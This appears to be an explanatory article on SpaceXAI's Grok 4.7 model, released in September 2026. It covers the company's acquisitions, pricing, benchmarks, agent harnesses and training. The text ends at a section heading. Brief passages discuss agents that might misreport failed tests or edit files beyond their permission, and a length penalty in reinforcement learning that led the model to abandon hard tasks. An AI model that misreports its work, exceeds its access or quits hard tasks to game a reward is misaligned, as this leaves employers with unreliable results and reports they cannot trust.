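# Grok 4.7: SpaceXAI's September 2026 model for coding and knowledge work

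## What SpaceXAI released on 21 September 2026

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. SpaceXAI, the artificial-intelligence unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026, 40 days after Grok 4.6. Grok began as a chatbot, but SpaceXAI aimed this release mainly at programmers and office workers. The launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), presents it as the company's most capable model for "coding and knowledge work". Prices start at $2 per million units of input text and $6 per million units of output text, the same as for Grok 4.6.

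The announcement's slogan was "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models." Much of the disagreement about Grok 4.7 is over which models are comparable and whether customers should care about the price per unit of text or per finished piece of work.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the startup xAI, which made the first Grok models, as a company separate from SpaceX. On 2 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had bought it. Reuters, in *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), described the purchase as one of the most ambitious tie-ups the technology sector had seen. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company, so it will just be SpaceXAI", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The name and logo formally changed on 6 July, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*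 (2026).

Also on 6 May, the company announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would get access to Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's supercomputers. SpaceXAI therefore rents computing power to a company it is trying to overtake. By July it was also leasing capacity to Google. Axios noted in *Scoop*, an article on the release of Grok 4.5, that as SpaceXAI's own needs grow, it may have to choose between training its models and leasing out computing power.

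The name has since changed again. President Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 4 October a user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI. Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change," but gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The new name was in use by 30 November. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) attributed that day's product news to "SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI". All three names refer to the same business, which was called SpaceXAI when it released Grok 4.7.

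### The Cursor purchase

The San Francisco startup Anysphere launched Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, in 2023. In April 2026, SpaceX disclosed that it had the right either to buy Anysphere or to pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, 2026). In June, days after its own shares began trading, SpaceX decided to buy the company.

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, all in stock. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*, Cursor's shares would convert into SpaceX shares at the average SpaceX price over the seven trading days before closing. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

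SpaceX was buying Cursor to strengthen its weak position in AI. Advisor Perspectives noted that few businesses had adopted xAI's products and that the unit had gone through job cuts and restructurings. The Decoder added that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, and described AI-assisted coding as one of the few parts of generative AI that make commercial sense. Cursor brought staff and a large following among professional programmers, and got access to SpaceX's chips in return.

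SpaceXAI had already trained Grok 4.5, released in early July, with Cursor before the deal closed. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the closing, so Grok 4.7 is the first model in the numbered series released since Cursor joined the company. This matters for the evidence because Cursor makes CursorBench 4.0, the coding test at the top of SpaceXAI's announcement, and the test's maker now has the same owner as the model's seller.

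In September, Cursor was a code editor and Grok Build was a separate SpaceXAI tool that ran in a terminal, a text-only window for typing commands. On 30 November the company retired the Cursor name and put both products under the Grok Build brand. "Grok Build" in a September test therefore means only the terminal tool, but in December it may mean the editor. The old terminal tool now runs on Cursor's underlying software and also accepts models from Anthropic, Google and others, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but it postponed the cutoff and has not announced a new date.

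### The model's specification

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a short word or part of a longer one. For example, "cat" is usually one token, while "recalibrated" may take three. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. Customers pay by the token, with separate rates for text the model reads and text it writes.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can consider at once. xAI's developer documentation, *grok-4.6*, lists a window of 500,000 tokens for the previous model, which is roughly 375,000 words, or several novels. Programming can fill it quickly because every file the model opens and every error message it receives takes up room, and once the window is full, some text has to be removed. Grok 4.7 appears to have the same size window, though SpaceXAI gave no figure at launch and wrote only that the model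 is better at "managing longer context".

The same caution applies to the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training material ends. xAI lists 1 February 2026 as the cutoff for Grok 4.6 in its documentation. The cutoff for Grok 4.7 appears to be May 2026, but the announcement doesn't give one. Training material ending in May would not cover SpaceX's completion of the Cursor purchase in August, so the model would have to get that information from a user or a search tool.

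SpaceXAI has not published Grok 4.7's parameter count, which is the number of adjustable values inside the model and the usual measure of its size. The company said only that Grok 4.7 uses a "new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6. A base model is the result of the first and longest phase of training. SpaceXAI also changed the later training, so outsiders cannot work out how much of any improvement came from size.

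### Agents and harnesses

SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 mainly to work as an agent. Unlike a chatbot, which takes a question and returns an answer, an agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results.

A model can only produce text, so to open files or run programs it needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools and carries out its requests. For example, when a developer asks for a repair to an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice, the harness sends the model that request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to search the code for the payment routine, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests a particular file, proposes an edit, and requests a run of the shop's automated tests. If a test fails, the harness returns the error message and the model tries something else, and this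 exchange can go on for hours.

At each step the model has to read the record of what has happened so far, and that record keeps growing. A long task can therefore fill the context window and use far more tokens than its final answer contains.

Cursor, Grok Build and Anthropic's Claude Code all include harnesses for programming. SpaceXAI also has a harness for more general work, Grok Bot, and trained Grok 4.7 to use it natively. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Grok Bot as a way to split a complex job among several agents, which work in parallel and check one another's output. The choice of harness can change how well a model performs, so an agent's test results always depend partly on the software around the model.

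### Reasoning effort and benchmarks

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Grok 4.7 has four levels: low, medium, high and xhigh. Higher levels use more tokens and take longer, so a developer might choose low to rename a variable and xhigh to track down a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

The setting also affects how to interpret results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. In the announcement's main table, nearly all the Grok 4.7 results come from the xhigh setting, while the Grok 4.6 results come from high. Grok 4.6 also had an xhigh setting, according to its entry in Sim, a tool for building AI agents. Some of the improvement in that table may therefore reflect extra thinking rather than a better model.

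DeepSWE is the exception, because SpaceXAI ran both models on it at high effort. Grok 4.6 scored 65.2%, and Grok 4.7 scored almost six percentage points higher. That is decent evidence of real progress on one kind of coding task, but not on the tasks in the other rows. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-hour work in a terminal, the score rose from 20.3% to 38.0%, but the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from the new model and how much from the higher effort setting.

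### Where customers could use it

On launch day, Grok 4.7 was available in Cursor, in Grok Build and through SpaceXAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. SpaceXAI also listed third-party coding harnesses, cloud platforms and model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. Customers could pay twice the price for a variant that produces text twice as fast. SpaceXAI also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners invitation-only access to the model's offensive security abilities for defence research.

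GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, later offered the model, and Amazon added it on 28 September to Bedrock, its service offering models from many companies. The Grok apps, where most people encounter Grok, got it only in October. That order fits a change of direction visible by July, when Axios observed that SpaceXAI was pitching Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agents than as a consumer chatbot.

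### The rival models

Four models recur in comparisons with Grok 4.7: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Fable replaced Opus as Anthropic's top model family in the middle of 2026. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release at the Trump administration's request, and planned the wide release for 9 July.

| Model | Maker | Release | Where SpaceXAI's announcement compares it with Grok 4.7 |
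|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | By 21 September 2026 | Main benchmark table, CursorBench cost chart, charts of office work and electrical engineering |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | By 21 September 2026 | CursorBench cost chart |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Wide release planned for 9 July 2026 | Main benchmark table, CursorBench cost chart |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By 21 September 2026 | Charts of office work and electrical engineering |

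Deutscher identified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's latest model on the day Grok 4.7 came out, and SpaceXAI included it in the charts of office work and electrical engineering. But every coding result in the announcement, including the cost chart behind its claim about price and performance, uses the older GPT-5.6 Sol instead. A buyer therefore can't use those results to judge how Grok 4.7 compared in coding with the best model OpenAI then sold.

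## Three views of the release

SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.7 as fast and cheap rather than as better than GPT-6 Astra, and Musk conceded the lead in coding agents to two rivals. Some critics think the model arrived late and the company is still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Others dispute that Grok 4.7 is cheap, because it generates so much text per answer that the bill can be large despite the low price per token.

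SpaceXAI released three models between 8 July and 21 September, which left reviewers little time with each. Much of the informed commentary is therefore about Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6, and some of it doesn't apply well to Grok 4.7.

### Fast and cheap enough for everyday work

In September Musk ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, after Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that speed and low cost make Grok an everyday workhorse. This makes sense if most of a programmer's requests are routine. A programmer with forty small repairs to make in a day may get more from a fast, cheap model that manages nearly all of them than from a slower one that can also handle the hardest.

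Musk had claimed more in August, when he declared Grok 4.6 number one in intelligence, speed and cost, according to Terzo (2026) in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*. That doesn't flatly contradict the September ranking, which covered only agentic coding. The September pitch was closer to the one for Grok 4.5 in July, when Musk wrote of "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios.

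Token prices support the slogan's "half the price". In SpaceXAI's table, Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth of the price of Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is wider for output, at $6 against $20 and $50. The announcement gives less support for "twice as fast", because it includes no speeds for rival models. Some of the press repeated both claims anyway. Caijing's *Grok4.7模型正式发布* (2026), a one-paragraph item in a Chinese business outlet, attributed them to the company and added Grok's token prices, but no rival's.

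SpaceXAI also cites the cost of whole tasks in Grok 4.7's favor. It plotted CursorBench 4.0 scores against average cost per task and placed Grok 4.7 on the price-performance frontier, meaning no rival was both cheaper and better. Deutscher reported an average of $4.69 per task for Grok 4.7, less than for Sol or Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI ran those two at settings that favor quality over economy, which raises both their costs and their scores.

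Cursor, which trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, offers it for projects that span research, implementation and several rounds of refinement. Its subscription plans include "significant usage" of Grok 4.7, so subscribers may rarely have to think about token prices.

Some outsiders accept the economic argument. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), published the day after Grok 4.6 came out, described price as "a decisive advantage for many users". It credited Musk with combining computing power, SpaceX's own data and a fast-growing coding platform. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, the software engineer Addy Osmani admitted to being sceptical about earlier Grok launches but called that model "a real value story". Techzine, a trade publication, thought companies worried about their token bills could switch quickly to Grok 4.5 from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

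Osmani and Techzine were praising the value of a model that used few tokens, though. Grok 4.7 uses far more, so their praise may not apply to it.

### Late to the frontier

Decrypt, a news site covering cryptocurrency and technology, called Grok 4.7 bigger but late to the frontier, the group of most capable models, in the headline of its launch story. Its summary put the model "still in second place". The word "still" is consistent with August, when Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, placed SpaceXAI alongside OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. Musk's own ranking was lower, but it covered only agentic coding.

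Martin Peers of The Information had made a similar complaint in July. He wrote that SpaceX was "late to the party" with Grok 4.5, because a model built for coding and agents was hardly new. He said the same of its tool for building telephone agents, since firms such as Sierra already sold similar tools. But he also saw the releases as a reminder that SpaceXAI was doing more than renting out its computing capacity.

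Other companies sold coding agents first, but a developer choosing a model in September cares how well each one works now. Being late matters more if the leaders have since moved on to harder work, as Techzine argued they had. It judged Grok 4.5 a legitimate option for businesses, helped by Cursor's position as the third most widely adopted coding agent, but not one of the new breed of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It placed Claude Fable 5 in a tier of its own.

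If Techzine's judgement also applies to Grok 4.7, the low price is useful mainly for tasks that several models can already do. Customers with harder problems would pay Anthropic's prices, because a low price is little help if the model fails.

Grok 4.7's results are too uneven for a single ranking to describe well. Deutscher noted that it easily beat Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design. A law firm and a chip designer could therefore reasonably rank these models differently.

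The harshest verdict came from McIntyre (2026), who suggested in *Musk Loses The AI Race* on 31 August that Musk's AI ambitions may be dragging down both SpaceX's rocket business and Starlink, its satellite network. McIntyre was judging Musk's investments three weeks before SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, so the article can't count as a review of the model. Eighteen days before that article, Axios had described Musk's AI comeback. Press opinion changed so much in under three weeks that neither headline is much of a guide to Grok 4.7.

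### A dearer task at the same token price

A customer's bill depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) makes the fullest case that the new model costs more to use even though the token price is unchanged. Using measurements by Artificial Analysis, it reports that an average task cost about $3.74 with Grok 4.7 on its xhigh setting, roughly double the $1.86 with Grok 4.6 on its default setting. It advises customers to budget by the task.

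Part of that doubling comes from the mismatch in effort settings, as with most of the gains in SpaceXAI's benchmark table. With both models at their default settings, Digital Matters found Grok 4.7 about 47% more expensive, at roughly $2.73 per task. This comparison is fairer, and the increase is still steep for a customer who changes only the model.

The extra text also takes time. SpaceXAI serves Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6, so if the new model writes twice as many tokens, it needs about twice as long. The same reasoning applies to "Twice as fast", since a model that produces text at twice a rival's speed but writes twice as much finishes at the same time.

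The general argument predates this release. In an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that "cost per task, not cost per token, is the true north star metric". Grok 4.5 did well by that standard. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its average cost at $0.31 per task and attributed this to both its low price and its sparing use of tokens. The tests may have changed since, so that figure may not be directly comparable with the September ones. Still, SpaceXAI's September slogan repeated the speed and low price from Musk's July pitch but omitted token efficiency.

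None of this contradicts SpaceXAI's cost chart, because Digital Matters compared Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6, while SpaceXAI compared it with more expensive rivals. A task can cost more with Grok 4.7 than with Grok 4.6 and still cost less than with Fable 5.1.

Cross (2026) raised a related doubt in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, arguing that the model, though built to run for hours, fails more often than it succeeds on benchmarks that test long tasks. Each step in a long task builds on earlier ones, so if a wrong tool call returns bad data, later steps rely on it and the mistake may surface only at the end. Cross recommended splitting a long job into smaller pieces and checking each before the next begins, but conceded that human checks reduce the savings agents are supposed to bring.

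Cross also estimated that, at a 19.6% success rate on legal tasks, a team would pay for about five runs to get each good result.

That calculation is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that every run has the same independent chance of success. A model may instead pass one task every time and fail another every time. Cross also took the number of tokens per run from a different set of tests. Most importantly, the rivals in SpaceXAI's table did worse on the same legal benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 6.7%, so by Cross's arithmetic it would need about fifteen runs. The result is a good reason to check any of these models' legal work, but it doesn't support choosing Fable 5.1 over Grok.

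PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, accounted for retries more carefully in a comparison of Grok 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.8. It assumed that each attempt uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens with every model, which costs $0.19 with Grok and $0.60 with Opus. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the token cost of a completed task. If Grok succeeds 65% of the time and Opus 90%, Grok is still cheaper, at $0.30 per completed task against $0.67.

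But PitchBook's wider analysis also includes a $17 cost of failure, which can reverse the result. If that charge applies to each failed attempt, it adds about $9.15 per completed task for Grok in this example and about $1.89 for Opus, a difference much larger than the 37 cents Grok saves on tokens. PitchBook also uses fixed token counts, so its analysis doesn't penalize a model for writing more, which is the problem Digital Matters raised.

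### Five questions in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over how well Grok 4.7 codes. SpaceXAI leads with results from CursorBench, which its own subsidiary makes, and Cursor also reports a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. Results from outside testers would be stronger evidence. The testers would need to compare Grok 4.7 with rivals that customers could buy, including GPT-6 Astra, using comparable harnesses and effort settings. They should also use tasks absent from every model's training material, so that no model can score well by remembering the answers.

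SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.7 "performs comparably to other frontier models" in office work. Scores based on which of two documents a judge prefers are useful evidence, but a judge may prefer a well-presented report that contains a wrong figure. It would help to have lawyers, accountants or nurses judge the work without knowing which model produced it, and to count the errors that would make a document unusable.

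A customer can also judge the release by the cost and speed of finished work. The cost is the total bill, including failed runs and the time staff spend checking, divided by the number of results good enough to use. Token prices and the average cost of an attempt aren't enough to work this out. Speed should likewise be measured from the request to an accepted result. Comparisons should be between models doing work of a similar standard, because a worse model can look cheap by stopping early.

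Grok 4.7 could be skilled and still not be reliable enough to work alone. SpaceXAI calls it the strongest model it has tested at refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. That evidence concerns deliberate misuse. An employer with a legitimate task needs to know whether the agent reports failed tests and changes only the files it has permission to change. The best evidence would come from comparing the agent's reports with what it actually did during long unsupervised runs.

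Finally, the company and its critics disagree about whether the gap to the leaders is closing. Grok 4.7 can improve on Grok 4.6 while SpaceXAI falls further behind, if Anthropic and OpenAI improve faster. Judging this requires results on the same tests for successive models from all three companies, with their release dates, so that the gap can be measured in months as well as points. If the gap shrank from Grok 4.5 through Grok 4.7 and stayed small after the next Anthropic and OpenAI releases, the late-entrant case would be much weaker.

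## How Grok 4.7 was built to work longer and check itself

AIXcaijing's *Grok 4.6上了牌桌，马斯克还差一部《奥德赛》* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press two days after Grok 4.6's release, found that on long jobs the model understood the problem, built a framework and got going quickly, but did not finish reliably. Most of the changes SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.7 address this weakness.

### A long task from plan to stop

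Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new payment provider. The shop's payment code is spread across sixty files. The old provider expects prices in dollars, and the new one expects them in cents.

The model first writes a plan to find every file that takes a payment, write one shared function that sends payments to the new provider, switch each file over to it, and test a purchase. Some harnesses let a person review the plan before anything changes. Grok Build has one mode for this and another for long unsupervised runs, according to Amplifying's profile of the tool, *Grok Build*.

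The model then searches the code for "charge" and finds a refunds file missing from the plan, so it revises the plan. After that, it edits the code and runs tests, perhaps hundreds of times.

The model can check its work by running tests, rereading its changes, comparing them with the original request, or buying something in a test copy of the shop. Each check uses tokens and time, and the model can skip it unless the harness requires it.

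In a typical harness, a run continues as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. The first reply without one ends the run and becomes the report to the user. A model can therefore stop before the task is finished, or keep polishing code that already works. How often it does either depends largely on its training.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the shared function passes prices through unchanged, so a $20 order reaches the new provider as 20 cents. All sixty files now rely on that function. If the model writes its tests with the same mistaken assumption, the tests pass, and the error may go unnoticed until a customer is undercharged.

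Retrying doesn't help much if the model never finds out what went wrong. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.6*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user complained that when Grok 4.6's code failed, the model immediately tried something else without investigating why. The user said the new approach often bypassed the real problem, and mistakes accumulated even when it worked. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common the fault was.

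Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is then about 61% over 50 steps (0.99^50) and about 13% over 200 steps (0.99^200).

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs some of its errors. If *e* is the error rate per step, *c* the share of errors it catches and *n* the number of steps, then:

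chance of success = (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

With a 1% error rate and 200 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Share of errors caught | Errors left per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 37% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |

In this calculation, catching half the errors has the same effect as making half as many. But checking can also introduce errors. If the agent catches 80% of its errors but also makes 0.3% of its correct steps wrong, its chance of success falls from 67% to about 37%.

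The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose the agent has a perfect test but runs it only at the end, and starts over after each failure. It would need about seven and a half runs on average, or nearly 1,500 steps. If it tested after every 20 steps and redid only the failed stretch, it would need about 245. This is why Cross advises splitting long jobs into smaller pieces. An agent that checks as it goes could get much of the benefit without a person supervising it.

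These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of Grok 4.7's reliability. In real work, many errors are harmless, and some steps are far harder than others. Errors also cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil dozens of later steps.

### What SpaceXAI changed in training

SpaceXAI described the improvements to the model in four sentences. It has been more open about the software around the model, and on 15 July it published the code of Grok Build, which it lists on GitHub as its "coding agent harness". Outsiders can therefore study how the harness runs the agent loop, but not how SpaceXAI trained the model.

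SpaceXAI trains its models in stages. In a post listed on Backlist, Musk said that an earlier model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished base and supplementary training, was being fine-tuned, and would begin reinforcement learning within days. In fine-tuning, a model learns from sample prompts paired with prepared answers. Grok 4.6 went through the same later stages, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI described changes only to the base model and to reinforcement learning.

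A larger base model, with more parameters, can store more facts and patterns. For example, it might be more likely to recall that payment providers often expect prices in cents. That would lower the error rate at each step, before any checking. But a larger model usually needs more hardware to run.

Deutscher noted that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases, so a new base model is a bigger change than the step from 4.6 to 4.7 suggests. SpaceXAI can't have built the whole model in the 40 days between the two releases. Musk had already given its size in July, before Grok 4.6 came out, so work on the two models must have overlapped.

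**Longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the payment job, the score might be 1 if the shop passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

SpaceXAI made this stage longer than it was for Grok 4.6 and weighted it "toward problems that take many hours to complete". Learning from such problems is slow, which is one reason to run the training for longer. A five-hour task yields one score in the time that repeating a five-minute exercise can yield sixty. That one score also doesn't show which of several hundred steps caused the success or failure, so the model needs many attempts before training can distinguish useful habits from luck.

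Short exercises take less compute, but a model that trains only on them is never rewarded for keeping notes or for going back to fix a mistake from three hours earlier. Tasks that are too easy also stop being useful, because when every attempt succeeds, the model has no failures to learn from, so its developer has to find harder problems as it improves.

SpaceXAI did not describe a separate method for teaching the model to check its work. Better checking could come from the reinforcement learning alone. If the model sometimes buys a test product before finishing the payment job, it will more often find the wrong price, pass the hidden tests and earn the reward in those attempts. Over many tasks, training would make such checks more common.

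The company published no figure for how many of its own mistakes Grok 4.7 catches (*c* in the formula above). The claim of better checking also isn't new. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok 4.6 was more likely to check for errors on long projects, yet the forum user found that model very poor at diagnosing failures. Grok 4.7's large gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 could come from better checking, but it could also come from a larger base model that makes fewer mistakes.

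**Better handling of long context.** If each step of the payment job adds 3,000 tokens to the record, a 500,000-token window fills up after about 166 steps. If the harness then replaces old material with a summary, the summary might leave out the customer's instruction not to touch last year's orders.

A model can manage its context better by requesting only the relevant part of a file, writing down decisions it will need later, or finding an old instruction among thousands of lines of test output. SpaceXAI has not said which of these improved. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would give a model practice at all three.

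### What the Grok Bot harness does

Finally, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to understand the Grok Bot harness "natively". Every harness has its own tools, format for requesting them and rules about when to ask a person for approval. A model can learn these from instructions at the start of a job, but it is likely to make fewer mistakes if it has already been trained on them. SpaceXAI credits this training with improving conversation and general knowledge work, rather than coding. Customers who use Grok 4.7 in another company's harness may benefit less.

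SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August, about six weeks before Grok 4.7. Each agent, or Bot, works on a computer in the cloud, so a job can continue after the user closes their laptop. A Bot can sign in to websites and apps and use them through the screen, which is useful for services with no API. It can also watch a task once and save it as a routine. InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguished Grok Bot from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are mainly for software development.

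Several Bots can work at once. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes staff running one Bot as a "chief of staff" over others that specialize in areas such as expenses, recruiting or bug fixes. The Bots message one another, share information in threads and pass work along. For example, an engineering Bot reproduces a product fault, files a ticket and hands the repair to a debugging Bot.

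Splitting a job this way can save time and context. If four agents each switch fifteen of the shop's payment files over, they can work in parallel, and each has a much shorter record to read. But the work has to be coordinated, since all four agents need the instruction that prices must be in cents.

SpaceXAI's launch post for Grok Bot describes handoffs and supervision but not the mutual checking that Deutscher reported, so it's unclear whether the harness requires such checks or only allows them. A second agent is most useful if it does something different from the first, such as placing a real test order. If both agents run on the same model and read the same mistaken summary, they are likely to make the same mistake. In the earlier formula, the reviewer may catch 80% of slips but almost none of the misunderstandings it shares with the first agent.

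People can check the work more independently, but much of Grok Bot's appeal is that they don't have to. The Bots return to the user when something needs approval. In the launch post, a SpaceXAI salesperson praised Grok Bot because "it does it without me verifying and reviewing". Skipping review may be fine for drafting follow-up emails, but it would be a bad way to run the payment job.

Access is another concern. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* noted that users give the agents their sign-in details, and that Grok Build had earlier been uploading whole code repositories, including any passwords or keys saved in them.

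### Why the model gave up too early

On 2 September Musk said that Grok 4.7 would come out in ten days. *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (Bianews, 2026) reported on 12 September that he had postponed the release because the model was giving up too early on hard problems. Musk suspected that reinforcement learning had penalized long answers too heavily, and said the model needed a few more days.

Developers have a good reason to penalize length. If a model earns a reward only for success, it has no incentive to be brief, and it may learn to produce pages of unnecessary reasoning. Customers pay for those pages and wait for them. The simplest remedy is to subtract something for every token:

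reward = success − λ × length

Here success is 1 or 0, length is measured in thousands of tokens, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. SpaceXAI has not published the formula it used, so the following example is invented. It shows the average reward for finishing or abandoning a hard or easy task under a light or heavy penalty.

| Behaviour | Chance of success | Tokens | Average reward, λ = 0.002 | Average reward, λ = 0.01 |
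|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task: keep working | 60% | 100,000 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Hard task: stop early | 10% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Easy task: finish | 95% | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Easy task: stop early | 20% | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With the light penalty, persistence yields a higher reward on both tasks. With the heavy one, stopping early yields more on the hard task, even though it fails nine times out of ten. The extra work raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, but it adds 90,000 tokens, which lower the reward by 0.90. Stopping early becomes the better choice on this task when λ rises above about 0.0056.

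The easy task is still worth finishing under either penalty, which matches Musk's description of a model that gave up when problems were hard. A developer could miss the fault for a while, because a model with too heavy a penalty may look pleasantly concise on everyday requests.

A length penalty is especially hard to combine with the rest of Grok 4.7's training, because SpaceXAI was giving the model more tasks that take many hours. Those tasks need a lot of tokens even when the model works efficiently. A λ that trims some padding from a ten-minute task can cancel the entire reward for a ten-hour one.

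A developer could use a gentler design that applies the penalty only to successful attempts and caps it at half the reward. In the invented example, with λ at 0.01, the model would earn an average of 0.30 by persisting on the hard task and 0.09 by stopping early. It would still earn more for a short solution than for a long one, but it would gain nothing by failing quickly.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after the delay was reported. That is too little time to train a new base model of this size, but the company could have lowered the penalty and continued reinforcement learning from a saved version. It hasn't said what it did. In the launch announcement, it wrote that the model "works longer on difficult tasks" but didn't mention the problem.

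Before the delay, Musk had promised that Grok 4.7 would use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6. But by Digital Matters' figures, the average task costs more with Grok 4.7, even though the token price is the same. A late reduction in the penalty would help explain the increase. The longer tasks in training could also have caused it, so the higher cost doesn't prove that SpaceXAI changed the penalty.

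### Size and training data

SpaceXAI has confirmed that the base model is new and larger, but the figure of 2.1 trillion parameters comes from Musk. Mullick (2026) reported it on 28 July in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. In September the Chinese technology site IT Home compared it with 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6, an increase of 40%.

Musk's figure of 2.1 trillion is plausible, because he is in a position to know and SpaceXAI's wording supports an increase. But some of his other statements about Grok 4.7 before its release turned out to be inaccurate, and the figure may describe a version or a plan that changed before launch. Besides the promise about tokens, he said the model would be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI launched it at the same speed. He also said it would surpass every other model, then ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding later that month.

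Musk's figure for the total number of parameters doesn't show how many the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and that fraction largely determines how fast and how cheaply they run. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and known limits, might give both the exact total and the fraction used, but SpaceXAI didn't link to one in its launch announcement.

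There is less evidence that Grok 4.7 learned from SpaceX's private engineering data. SpaceXAI's launch announcement does not mention any SpaceX data. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Musk claimed that SpaceXAI had a strong and unique body of training material and said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering. His remarks could be read as referring to rocket designs and test records, particularly since Axios had listed SpaceX's own data among his advantages in August.

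SiliconANGLE reported that the company gave Grok 4.6 "high-quality engineering data", but that could mean software engineering data. AIXcaijing cautioned that organizational and regulatory limits restrict data sharing among Musk's businesses. For example, US export controls cover much rocket technology, and a model trained on it and sold worldwide might reproduce it.

The evidence for the use of Cursor data is stronger. In his post about the earlier 1.5-trillion-parameter model, Musk wrote that supplementary training had included "a lot of Cursor data" and that there was "more to come". Records of programmers accepting, rejecting and correcting an assistant's work would be valuable for training a coding agent, but Musk didn't say what the data contained or whether the additional data went into Grok 4.7.

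## How well it does on long coding tasks

Grok 4.7 is a better coding agent than Grok 4.6, and the improvement is clearest on long jobs in a terminal. At launch it coded about as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not as well as Claude Fable 5.1. With both models at their highest settings, Grok 4.7 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5.1 on Cursor's benchmark, but more on an independent benchmark.

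### How Cursor builds its benchmark

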